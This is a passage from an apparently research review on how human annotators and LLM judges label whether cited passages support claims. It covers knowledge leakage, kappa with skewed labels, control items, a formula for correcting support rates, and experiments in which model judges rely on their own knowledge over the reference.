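| Number | Each Ebola case typically leads to 1.5 to 2 others | Each case leads to 2 others |

An annotator who checks the Ebola claim part by part will find the disease, the measure and the number 2 in the passage. Splitting the claim further doesn't help, because no separate part is missing. Annotators who are told only to look for missing information can therefore miss overstatements. If annotators notice the problem, the strict label still groups the claim with claims whose citations are completely irrelevant, although restoring one word or a range would often fix it.

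Two research assistants independently decided whether each of 433 candidate pairs contained a real overstatement. Their agreement was good (kappa = 0.78), but they could compare the accurate and overstated versions side by side, with the relevant words already suggested. Ordinary annotators see only the claim the system made.

The final test used 198 pairs and four model judges. When the instructions asked only whether the passage supported the claim, the judges failed to score the accurate version higher in 47.2% of comparisons. The failure rate fell to 24.5% when the instructions also asked whether the claim was stronger than the passage allowed. Removing the list of five types of overstatement from the longer instructions gave the same result, so the question about strength seems to have mattered more than the list.

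People might benefit from the same instruction, but the experiment tested only models. The pairs were also chosen because small differences in wording mattered, so the failure rates don't measure how common overstatements are in ordinary answers.

### Kappa when one label dominates

Suppose two annotators label 100 claims and agree on 90. Their kappa depends on how often they use each label.

| Labels | Both say yes | Both say no | Disagree | Expected agreement | Kappa |
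|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Each says yes 90% of the time | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

In the second case, chance agreement is already 82%, so 90% is less than halfway from there to perfect agreement.

If two annotators each mislabel 5% of claims, at random and independently, their kappa will be about 0.81 when half the claims are supported, but only about 0.61 when 90% are. Someone who compares the two kappas may wrongly conclude that the annotators worked less carefully in the second case, even though their accuracy is the same in both.

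Kappa can be near zero or negative even when raters agree on most labels. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning, one set of ratings had 78.6% exact agreement and a kappa of −0.11. The paper calls this the kappa paradox and credits a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of labels but had an overall kappa of 0.067, because nearly all the labels were "correct".

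The second paper therefore also reports a version of kappa that adjusts for unequal label frequencies. With two labels, this adjusted kappa is twice the observed agreement minus 1, so it would be 0.80 in both rows of the table. But it doesn't show how much the annotators agree on which claims to reject. Both annotators reject 45 of the 55 claims that at least one of them rejects when the labels are evenly split, but only five of 15 when most labels are yes.

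In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three model judges answered "false" to one question for nearly every item, so their agreement was high. The paper interprets their low kappa as disagreement about which items deserved the rare "true".

The rarer citation label is often the important one, because evaluators want to find the bad citations. Adjusting kappa upwards can make it seem that annotators identify bad citations reliably when they don't. Reporting agreement on each label separately is more informative. In the second row of the table, when one annotator says yes, the other agrees 94% of the time, but when one says no, the other agrees only half the time.

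How partial support is counted also affects kappa, because it changes how often each label appears. In the TREC data, counting partial support as "no" gives 74% agreement between annotators and GPT-4o and a kappa of 0.47. Counting it as "yes" gives slightly higher agreement, 75%, but a kappa of only 0.37, because most labels are then "yes". Projects that treat partial support differently can't compare their kappas directly.

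### What a strict rubric removes and hides

A strict rule treats partial support as no support, so annotators don't have to distinguish between the two. That distinction accounted for about two-fifths of the disagreements between annotators and GPT-4o at TREC. The rule also prevents a claim from earning credit when its most important part lacks evidence. If an annotator's memory only raises a label from "none" to "partial", the strict score doesn't change.

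But the strict rule makes the error larger when annotators fill in the last missing part of a claim's support from memory. Moving a claim from "partial" to "full" adds a whole point under the strict rule, compared with half a point under three levels. If annotators wrongly made this change for a tenth of the 1,652 partly supported sentences at TREC, the strict score would rise by 2.4 percentage points and the half-credit score by 1.2. Agreement between annotators wouldn't reveal the error if they had the same knowledge.

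The strict label also doesn't record why a claim failed. Annotators mark a claim "not supported" whether the problem is a missing date, an overstated finding or an irrelevant page, and a separate label for whether the claim is true doesn't distinguish these problems either. For accepted claims, the label doesn't show whether the annotator checked every part or passed a sentence that seemed mostly right.

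Projects can keep some of this information by recording three levels of support and applying the strict rule only when they calculate the score, as RAGTIME did. Other researchers can then recalculate the results with a different rule, but they can't tell which part of a claim lacked support unless the annotators recorded that too.

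## Ways to enforce the rule and check that it is followed

Annotators can't forget what they know, and nobody can see whether they used it. So many projects do more than tell annotators to use only the passage. Some hide the source at first, or use renamed or invented sources. Others add rules and steps to the labelling, or test the finished labels.

### Closing off other sources

The annotation protocol in *ragR*, an April 2026 paper, is a detailed example. Its two annotators had to judge each item using only what their workbook displayed. They weren't allowed to search the web, consult other sources, use AI tools or rely on their own knowledge of the subject. They couldn't see each other's labels or the software's, and they couldn't discuss their labels until both had finished.

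Organisers can enforce some of these rules. For example, they can keep other people's labels out of the workbook, and they could block web searches on annotators' computers. They have no similar way to enforce the ban on using subject knowledge.

Under the protocol, annotators should also decide doubtful cases by the most literal evidence shown, without filling gaps from their own knowledge. The article about Jack Nicklaus's green jacket, for example, wouldn't support the claim that he won the Masters. Because annotators following this rule may reject harmless rewordings, the protocol expressly allows paraphrase. If a case was still borderline, annotators used their best judgement and could explain it in a note.

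Nobody measured the effect of these rules, because both annotators followed the same protocol. Their kappa for support was higher on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* (0.749) than on the anatomy textbook or a policy brief about social media (both about 0.6). The annotators may have agreed more on *Alice* because they both remembered it, but the difference could also be chance, since each set had so few unsupported statements.

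Guidelines can also explain how to label claims that are true but unsupported, or supported but possibly false. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) asked 18 veterinary students, recent graduates and practitioners to check claims against short excerpts from research articles. Two sentences in the guidelines explained that a true claim without support gets a "no", and that a supported claim gets a "yes" even if the annotator suspects the source is wrong. The annotators judged nearly half the claims unsupported, with an inter-annotator agreement (alpha) of 0.623. The two sentences took little effort to add, but there was no comparison group without them, so their effect is unknown.

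### Marking the evidence

Annotators who have to select the supporting text may notice when there isn't any. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), annotators checked claims from Wikipedia biographies by first selecting up to three sentences from the cited source that gave the strongest evidence for or against each claim. They then scored the claim from −1 (fully refuted) to 1 (fully supported) based on those sentences.

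A language model later labelled the full dataset. Under its written instructions, a detail such as London being in England counts as supported only if one of the selected sentences states it, even if the labeller already knows it or the document mentions it elsewhere.

Having annotators mark the text that supports their label should work well when the passage leaves out a date. An annotator who thinks the passage about the world's fair gave the year 1889 will look for the year and not find it. Marking works less well when the passage is vague. Someone who remembers *A Christmas Carol* can mark the sentence in which the Spirit points to a grave and still believe it identifies the grave as Scrooge's. But a second person can then see which sentence the annotator relied on and question it.

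Annotators often mark different sentences for the same claim. In a pilot with 160 claims, Walden and colleagues measured an average overlap of 0.54, where 1 means identical selections and 0 means no sentence in common. Alpha for the support scores was also 0.54. Some differences in selection may be harmless, since a source can state the same fact twice. Marking also takes time. Ding and colleagues found that locating the evidence was the slowest part of their annotation, although careful annotators must locate it whether or not they mark it.

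The best measurement of the effect comes from a different task, judging whether web pages are relevant to a search. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) had some crowdworkers also copy two or three sentences from the page to justify their answer. Individual workers matched the official labels 80% of the time with the quotation and 65% without it, and agreement between workers (kappa) rose from 0.61 to 0.79. Nobody used the quotations to filter or correct the labels. Workers who had done at least 20 tasks took 29 seconds on average, two seconds more than without the quotation. In an earlier study that Kutlu and colleagues discuss, though, marking reasons doubled the time.

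*ER-Test* (2022) found no such gain in agreement. Kappa was 0.74 when crowdworkers gave only a label and 0.70 when they also marked the words that supported it. The researchers paid 35 cents per item for both tasks and 25 cents for the label alone. They had removed people who submitted low-effort answers, whereas Kutlu and colleagues let anyone take part. Requiring a quote may therefore mainly stop people from answering without reading. If so, it would help less with conscientious annotators who misjudge a passage because of what they already know.

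Annotators also have nothing to quote when a passage doesn't support a claim. If accepting a claim requires finding a sentence and rejecting it takes one click, annotators in a hurry have a reason to reject. That would offset some knowledge leakage, but only by causing annotators to reject claims that the passage does support.

### Written reasons

A Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) project on Arabic claims about numbers and dates forbids annotators from using personal knowledge or doing their own web searches. Annotators record the decisive passage and where it appears, including the row and column if it is in a table. They also note any conversion of units or calendar dates. If the evidence is insufficient, they explain in writing what is missing.

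Written reasons can also show where annotators used background knowledge. For *AVeriTeC*, a collection of 4,568 claims that journalists had fact-checked, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) had annotators write a justification for each verdict. The justifications could go beyond the evidence by using common sense. For example, if the claim is that half of a group had been vaccinated by 1 February, and the evidence puts the figure at 33% on 31 January, the annotator may reason that such a jump in one day is unlikely. The written justification lets readers see this step, even if they think it goes too far.

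But annotators can't write down knowledge they didn't notice using, and some will choose a label first and think of a reason afterwards. Kutlu and colleagues decided against free-form reasons because many would be irrelevant and hard to check. People also disagree about reasons more than about labels. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), two annotators judged 250 scientific claims and agreed on the main label for 94.4%. Both found the evidence insufficient for 215 claims, but they agreed on the kind of insufficiency for only 54.9% of these. Reporting why citations fail therefore requires explanations from more than one person.

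### Training and qualification tests

Training can correct a misunderstanding, such as the belief that a true claim should always pass. Ding and colleagues had annotators study standard examples and pass a quiz on difficult cases before they started. Claims that need an outside fact had a separate category, and annotators searched the web for that fact. In the veterinary project, annotators watched an instructional video and did a pilot, which Kartáč and colleagues used to test them and to clarify ambiguities in the guidelines.

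*RINI* (2026) describes a stricter test. Reviewers saw 60 pairs of statements and decided from the wording alone which statement in each pair made the stronger unsupported assertion. The researchers had constructed the pairs, so they knew the answers, which they kept from the reviewers. To pass, a reviewer had to give a definite answer to at least 48 pairs, and the lower end of the confidence interval for their accuracy had to be at least 75%. All five reviewers passed, and one got 59 of the 60 right.

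None of these projects compared trained annotators with untrained ones. The *RINI* test confirmed that the reviewers could do the task, but it didn't improve the group because it excluded no one. People may also be more careful in a test than on the hundredth item of ordinary work.

### A "cannot tell" option

An annotator who doesn't understand a passage and can't decline to label the claim has to guess, and could easily base the guess on whether the claim seems true. Walden and colleagues let annotators tick a box marked "I'm Uncertain", for instance when a source was too technical for them.

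Guidelines need to distinguish passages the annotator can't understand from passages that don't settle the claim. When a passage doesn't settle the claim, the citation fails and the label should be "not supported". Someone else should judge any passage the annotator can't understand. If one button covered both cases, a project would either lose failed citations from its results or count difficult passages as failed citations.

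Claims that annotators report being uncertain about seem to be harder to label. In *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of detecting unsupported claims, agreement between annotators (alpha) dropped to 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator was uncertain. Sending these claims to another annotator takes more work, but probably less than relabelling everything.

The main risk of offering a neutral or "unclear" answer is that annotators use it to avoid hard decisions. Kutlu and colleagues left out a neutral answer for this reason, and *RINI* allowed at most 20% of answers to be "unclear".

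A project also has to decide which final label to give a claim when only some annotators choose "cannot tell". Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three professional annotators check each of 1,913 Japanese claims against up to ten web pages. If one annotator chose "supported" and the other two found too little information, the final label was "supported". That rule makes sense when one annotator may have found a page that the others missed, but it would be a bad rule for a single cited passage. If each of three annotators independently accepted true but unsupported claims 20% of the time, at least one would accept such a claim 49% of the time, while a majority would accept it only 10% of the time.

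### Relabelling from the passage alone

New annotators can check finished labels by judging the same claims from the recorded passages. In their October 2026 study, Niwa and colleagues gave 50 claims, with the passages the original annotators had quoted, to two people who hadn't worked on the dataset. All three sets of labels agreed on 94% of the claims.

This suggests that the quoted passages were usually enough to reach the verdicts, and that the original annotators didn't often rely on other pages or their own private knowledge. But the 94% represents 47 of 50 claims, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 98%. The original annotators also recorded no passage when they found too little information, so the check is most informative about the claims they accepted or refuted.

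Relabelling can't rule out that annotators relied on knowledge they all share. For example, one claim was about whether it costs money to call an ambulance in Japan. Most adults there probably know the answer, so old and new annotators could agree on the label even if the passage didn't answer the question. The check would be more sensitive if the relabelling were done by people unlikely to know the facts, such as people in another country reading a translation.

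*AVeriTeC* comes closer to this, and it applied the check to every claim. The first annotator worked from a journalist's fact-checking article, which usually revealed the verdict, and collected evidence in the form of questions and answers. A second annotator, who hadn't seen the article, reached a verdict from that evidence alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded the claim if the verdicts still differed. Between 24% and 28% of the claims, depending on the part of the dataset, went through both steps again. Some of the first annotators may have thought their evidence proved more than it did because they already knew the verdict, but the rate doesn't measure this directly, since either annotator could have made a mistake.

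The choice of second annotator matters because an expert in the same field as the first understands the papers but also shares the specialist knowledge that could fill a gap in the evidence. For *SciVer* (2025), a test of claims about scientific papers, a second expert in the same field marked the evidence and labelled each claim, and a third settled any differences. Agreement on the labels was 94.0%.

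The second set of labels can also be wrong, so somebody has to go back to the text to settle each disagreement. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), experts found 19 unfaithful story summaries that the original annotators had accepted, but missed 11 that those annotators had caught.

### Planting true but unsupported claims

A control item is an item with a known answer, mixed in with the others to test annotators. Many control items do not show whether annotators are using outside knowledge. Kutlu and colleagues point out that workers can easily recognise a question such as "What is the third word on this page?", answer it and still do the real task carelessly. A claim with a deliberate error is a better test, but an annotator can reject it from memory without reading the passage.

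To measure knowledge leakage, the control items should pair true claims that annotators are likely to know with passages that almost support them. A researcher could start with a supported claim and either delete the sentence with the crucial fact from its passage or cite the preceding paragraph instead. Somebody who doesn't know the subject should then confirm that the fact can't be worked out from the text that annotators will see. If annotators accept 20 of 100 such items, the estimated rate of wrong acceptance is 20%.

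The control items should also include claims that their passages fully support, because otherwise an annotator who rejects everything will get a perfect score. Other control items should be true but obscure claims whose passages have the same kind of gap as those for the familiar claims. Annotators can't fill those gaps from memory, so if they accept the obscure claims as often as the familiar ones, the problem is careless reading.

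None of the projects described above appears to have planted items of this kind. At the $2.50 per label that Niwa and colleagues paid, it would cost $750 to have three annotators each label 100 control items, not counting the work of writing them.

### Correcting the support rate

Researchers can also use the results from the control items to correct a system's score. Let m be the measured share of claims labelled as supported, t the share of claims that are true, and l the share of true but unsupported claims that annotators wrongly accept. Let s be the unknown actual share of supported claims.

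If every supported claim is true, the share of claims that are true but unsupported is t − s. Annotators accept all the supported claims and a fraction l of the true but unsupported ones, so

m = s + l(t − s)

Solving for s gives

s = (m − tl) / (1 − l)

Suppose annotators label 64% of a system's claims as supported, 80% of its claims are true, and annotators accept 20% of the control items. Then s = (0.64 − 0.80 × 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60. The cited evidence supports 60% of the claims, and the other four percentage points of the 64% came from leakage.

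The correction needs separate truth labels, because support labels alone give m but not t. Without t, nobody can tell how many claims annotators were at risk of wrongly accepting. Truth labels for a random sample of claims are enough to estimate t.

The formula is a special case of a method epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the general version to model judges. The general version also corrects for good items being wrongly rejected, which the simpler formula assumes never happens.

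That is one of several assumptions. Every supported claim must be true and receive the label "supported", annotators must never accept a false claim that lacks support, and the control items must be as tempting as the real ones. The table shows what happens to the example, where true support is 60%, when one assumption fails at a time.

| What goes wrong | Measured support | Corrected support |
|---|---|---|
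| Nothing | 64% | 60.0% |
| Annotators reject 5% of the supported claims | 61% | 56.3% |
| Annotators accept 5% of the false, unsupported claims | 65% | 61.3% |
| 5% of the supported claims are false | 65% | 60.8% |
| Annotators accept 30% of the real true but unsupported claims, but only 20% of the control items | 66% | 62.5% |
| The truth labels put the share of true claims at 85% instead of 80% | 64% | 58.8% |

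Wrongly rejected claims do the most damage here. They leave the corrected figure at 56.3%, which is 3.7 points below the true 60%, while the uncorrected 61% is only one point too high. A project that also plants supported control items can estimate how often annotators wrongly reject claims and use the general formula, which gives 60% again. Mistakes in the truth labels matter less, since an error of five points in t changes the result by only 1.25 points.

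Using more control items also makes the corrected figure more precise. If annotators accept 20 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for l is about 13% to 29%, and corrected support lies between 57.5% and 61.5%. If they accept 4 of 20, the range for corrected support widens to 53% to 63%, even before allowing for uncertainty in m and t.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for several systems can bias the comparison if a judge's error rates differ between them. The paper is about model judges, but the arithmetic is the same for people. The earlier systems A and B have true support of 60% and 40%. If annotators recognise all of A's sources and none of B's, they wrongly accept 40% of A's true but unsupported claims and none of B's, so the measured gap is 28 points instead of 20.

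If the project mixes both kinds of source in its control items and uses the average rate of 20% for both systems, the corrected figures are 65% and 30%. The gap grows to 35 points, so the correction makes the comparison worse. With separate rates of 40% and 0%, the formula gives the right answers, 60% and 40%. Each system therefore needs its own control items, made from the kinds of source it cites.

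## Whether model judges keep to the evidence

A model judge has usually been trained on far more text than any annotator has read, so it has more outside knowledge to set aside. Developers can instruct it to use only the cited passage, as guidelines instruct annotators, but experiments show that models, like people, don't always comply.

### Swapping the reference answer

Many evaluations give a judge a question, a reference answer and a system's answer, then ask whether the two answers match. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers with wrong ones. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they changed the reference from "Shere Khan" to "Bing Russell", an American actor. A judge that followed the reference would accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

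The January 2026 study tested 13 judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on questions from four datasets. Each judge graded a true and a false answer to each question, first with the original reference and then with the swapped one. Some swapped references were answers taken at random from other questions, and others were plausible wrong answers that GPT-5 wrote.

The table gives results for five of the judges on science questions with random swaps. A perfect judge would score 100% in every column.

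| Judge | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with swapped reference | False answers matching the swapped reference: accepted | True answers contradicting it: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

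GPT-4o mostly made the mistake of rejecting false answers that matched the reference, which is like rejecting a false claim that its citation supports. Qwen-3-4B-think, a small model that reasons before it answers, mostly made the opposite mistake and accepted true answers that the reference contradicted. This second mistake probably matters more for citation labels, because it resembles accepting a true but unsupported claim.

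GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any dataset, but it still seemed to accept true answers slightly too often. On the science questions, it rejected 95.2% of the false answers when the reference was true, and 91.8% of the true answers when the reference was false. On questions people had typed into Google, the figures were 97.1% and 92.6%.

Random swaps can be absurd, and a sensible person who saw Bing Russell's name might also suspect a clerical error. GPT-4o lost less with the plausible swaps, between 8.4 and 22.0 points depending on the dataset. Lee and colleagues had people check how the items were constructed, but didn't have people grade them under the same instructions, so the results don't show whether models are worse than annotators at keeping to the evidence.

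### Evidence that the judges used their own knowledge

To test whether the judges' own knowledge caused the errors, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered differently from the dataset and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could evidently handle a swapped reference when it matched their own answer.

This comparison is less conclusive than it looks. For these questions, the original reference, not the swapped one, conflicts with the judge's answer, so a judge that always relied on its own answer should have done worse with the original. The actual judge did about equally well with both, perhaps because models rely less on their own answers when those answers are wrong.

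Two other results point to the judges' knowledge as the cause. The judges lost more accuracy when the wrong reference named somebody famous (for example, Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man) than when it named somebody obscure. They also lost more on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

Telling GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the reference helped only partly, reducing its loss on the science questions with random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased that loss to 66.2 points, although it helped with plausible swaps. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had relied on facts that contradicted the reference.

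### Judging answers drawn from a passage

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found a similar problem with answers based on longer texts. In one example, a passage states that most toothaches can be treated at home, then recommends sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether someone can treat a toothache without a dentist, and the reference answer was "Yes". A model repeated the passage's advice, and GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

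This warning, like the pharmacist's, belongs in a separate label, because GPT-4o was supposed to judge only whether the answer agreed with the reference.

On 50 examples, GPT-4o's average kappa with human annotators was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. The sample is small, so if the two labels were equally common, the difference would amount to about three examples.

A later version of the paper added GPT-5.2, which had to answer multiple-choice questions from a passage alone. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in an implausible way than when the two agreed. Sun and colleagues suggest that the problem with judges may therefore grow as models improve. But they tested GPT-5.2 only on answering questions, and GPT-5 did well as a judge in the swapped-reference experiment. Checking whether two short answers match may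 be easier than answering from an implausible passage.

Neither experiment tests the most important case for citations, a true claim whose passage merely omits the crucial fact. An older paper, *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023), comes closest. It asked models whether one statement followed from another, then replaced the first statement with a random one so that the answer should always be no. The models still answered yes more often when they recalled the second statement as true.

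### Models from late 2026

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the swapped-reference test on the newest models. Two studies from November 2026 are similar, but neither collects support labels.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents supporting wrong answers to questions the models could already answer. The models usually adopted the document's answer, except in one dataset with openly counterfactual documents. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers more often than the other three models. Only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict.

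In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), model judges had to decide whether claims were true. Google's Gemini Pro accepted 6% of false claims about well-known facts when it saw the claims alone, and 31% when it also saw three invented reports, each worded differently. The task allowed outside knowledge, so accepting a false claim because of the reports was a mistake.

Recent models therefore often follow a document over their own knowledge, even when they shouldn't. That might make them better at accepting false claims that a passage supports. We can infer little from these experiments about whether models would reject a true claim that the passage doesn't address, because every document took a position.

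### When annotators see more than the judge

Comparing a judge's labels with those of human annotators is a fair test only if the judge and the annotators had the same evidence. In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) combined seven datasets of claims and evidence and examined 321 of GPT-3.5's errors. They attributed 66.0% of these errors to overlooked or misread details, and 26.8% to differences between what the model and the annotators could see.

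In some of the datasets, annotators had read whole web pages and picked out the text they thought useful, while the model received only those extracts. Annotators had often also judged earlier sentences of the same answer. A model could therefore label an extract correctly and still appear wrong. GPT-3.5 is long outdated, but this mismatch would distort a test of any model judge.

Such errors can be hard to classify. One claim is that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*, but the extract says only that "Pickler" and her partner won. The annotators rejected the claim because the name was ambiguous. GPT-3.5 accepted it, commenting that Kellie Pickler "did indeed win". It may have drawn on its training data for the result, or treated both names as referring to the same person.

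The other claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The annotators accepted it and GPT-3.5 didn't. Li and colleagues think the extract can't establish the claim and that the annotators may have relied on the rest of the page. But the extract says that by 2026 it will be 24 years since Ireland last played in the finals, so a reader can work out the year by subtraction. GPT-3.5 got 1994, so the disagreement may come from its arithmetic rather than from the annotators using more evidence.

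### Agreement between people and models

Even when a model judge and human annotators are given the same evidence, the judge can match the human labels by making the same mistakes. Suppose that, of 100 claims, 70 are supported, 20 are true but unsupported, and 10 are false and unsupported. Annotators wrongly accept eight of the 20 because they know the facts, and label the rest correctly. A judge that labels every claim correctly will agree with the annotators on 92 claims, with a kappa of 0.79. A judge that accepts the same eight from memory, and is otherwise correct, will agree on all 100. A developer who chooses the judge with the higher agreement will therefore choose the less accurate one.

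Famous facts are the likeliest source of shared mistakes, because people hear them often and models meet them often in training. Low agreement is also hard to interpret, since a judge may differ from the annotators by being stricter, more careless or more accurate. (GPT-4o's disagreements with annotators at TREC left the same doubt.)

Adding more judges may not help, because models from different companies can wrongly reject the same answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, asked models from four laboratories to grade short answers without any reference. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. When five judges voted, the majority rejected 10 or 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic. The researchers had deliberately made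 these judges strict, and giving them a passage to check against might have prevented some of the errors.

Automatic checkers can also disagree widely about whether a citation supports a claim. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), a specialised checker called MiniCheck found 28.8% of 2,000 claims unsupported, while a language model found only 11.0%. Both rejected the same 8.7%. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a vote can't settle such disagreements, because averaging several thresholds doesn't show which is right. Researchers need items with known answers to determine that.

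### Asking models without the source

Withholding the source is one way to estimate how much a judge could fill in from memory. In *Think Before you Write*, Papoudakis, Lapata and Keller (2026) asked models to describe characters in books, sometimes from only the book's title and the character's name, and scored each description by how well its facts matched those in a reference description.

| Books | GPT-4.1-mini without the text | GPT-4.1-mini with the full text |
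|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg (mostly older novels and plays) | 17.36 | 22.05 |
| Novels published in 2022–2023 | 10.01 | 28.49 |

Without the text, GPT-4.1-mini got 79% of its full-text score on the Gutenberg books, but only 35% on the recent novels. Some of this could be guesswork, since a title and a name can reveal a lot. Still, a judge that knows older books this well could easily supply what is missing from a passage of *A Christmas Carol*, as annotators might.

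The same method works for model judges. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three judges look for unsupported claims with and without the source. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves unflagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

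So memory alone can't explain the judges' higher scores. But a judge can use the source for most claims and its memory for a few, and an overall score won't show which. Researchers would need to find out which claims the judge has memorized as true, then check whether it accepts those more often than others when the source doesn't support them.

### What makes models easier to test

Such a test would be hard to run on people, because asking them whether a claim is true reminds them of the answer before they read the passage. A model can answer that question in one session and label the passage in another, with no memory of the first. The researcher also controls the model's entire input.

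Lai and Huang (2026) used this approach in *FutureBench* to study how models answer questions. They asked each model up to 3,629 questions about news events, first without a passage. They then supplied three passages for each question (one with the correct answer, one with a false answer and one with no answer) and varied the instructions.

The instructions made a large difference. For events the models could have learned about in training, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time when it could use its own knowledge, and 74.8% when the prompt told it to check the passage's reliability and then answer from the passage. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the share rose from 33.9% to 87.0%. This is bad for someone who wants true answers, but a citation judge is supposed to follow the passage.

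The second prompt also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy when the passage was correct, from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model declined to answer. An instruction that stops a judge from using its memory could likewise make it reject claims that the passage supports, so developers need to test the instruction on both supported and unsupported claims.

The passages without an answer could also serve as control items for knowledge leakage. If a judge accepted 12% of true but unsupported claims when it could produce the missing fact without the passage, and 4% when it couldn't, the eight-point difference would be an estimate of leakage, provided the passages had similar gaps in both cases.

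Using more control items makes the estimate more precise. If a judge accepts 200 of 1,000 control items, the 95% confidence interval is about 17.6% to 22.6%, compared with 13% to 29% for 20 out of 100. Having three people each label 1,000 items at $2.50 per label would cost $7,500, and testing a second set of instructions would cost as much again. People still have to check that the altered passages lack the fact, but only once.

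Developers should also leave irrelevant material out of the prompt, since telling a judge to ignore it may not be enough. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which judges shifted their scores towards earlier ones they were told to disregard.

Each new judge needs its own test. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge and found many more unsupported claims in the same answers. The paper compared two systems, and the small difference between them measured with Haiku disappeared with Sonnet.
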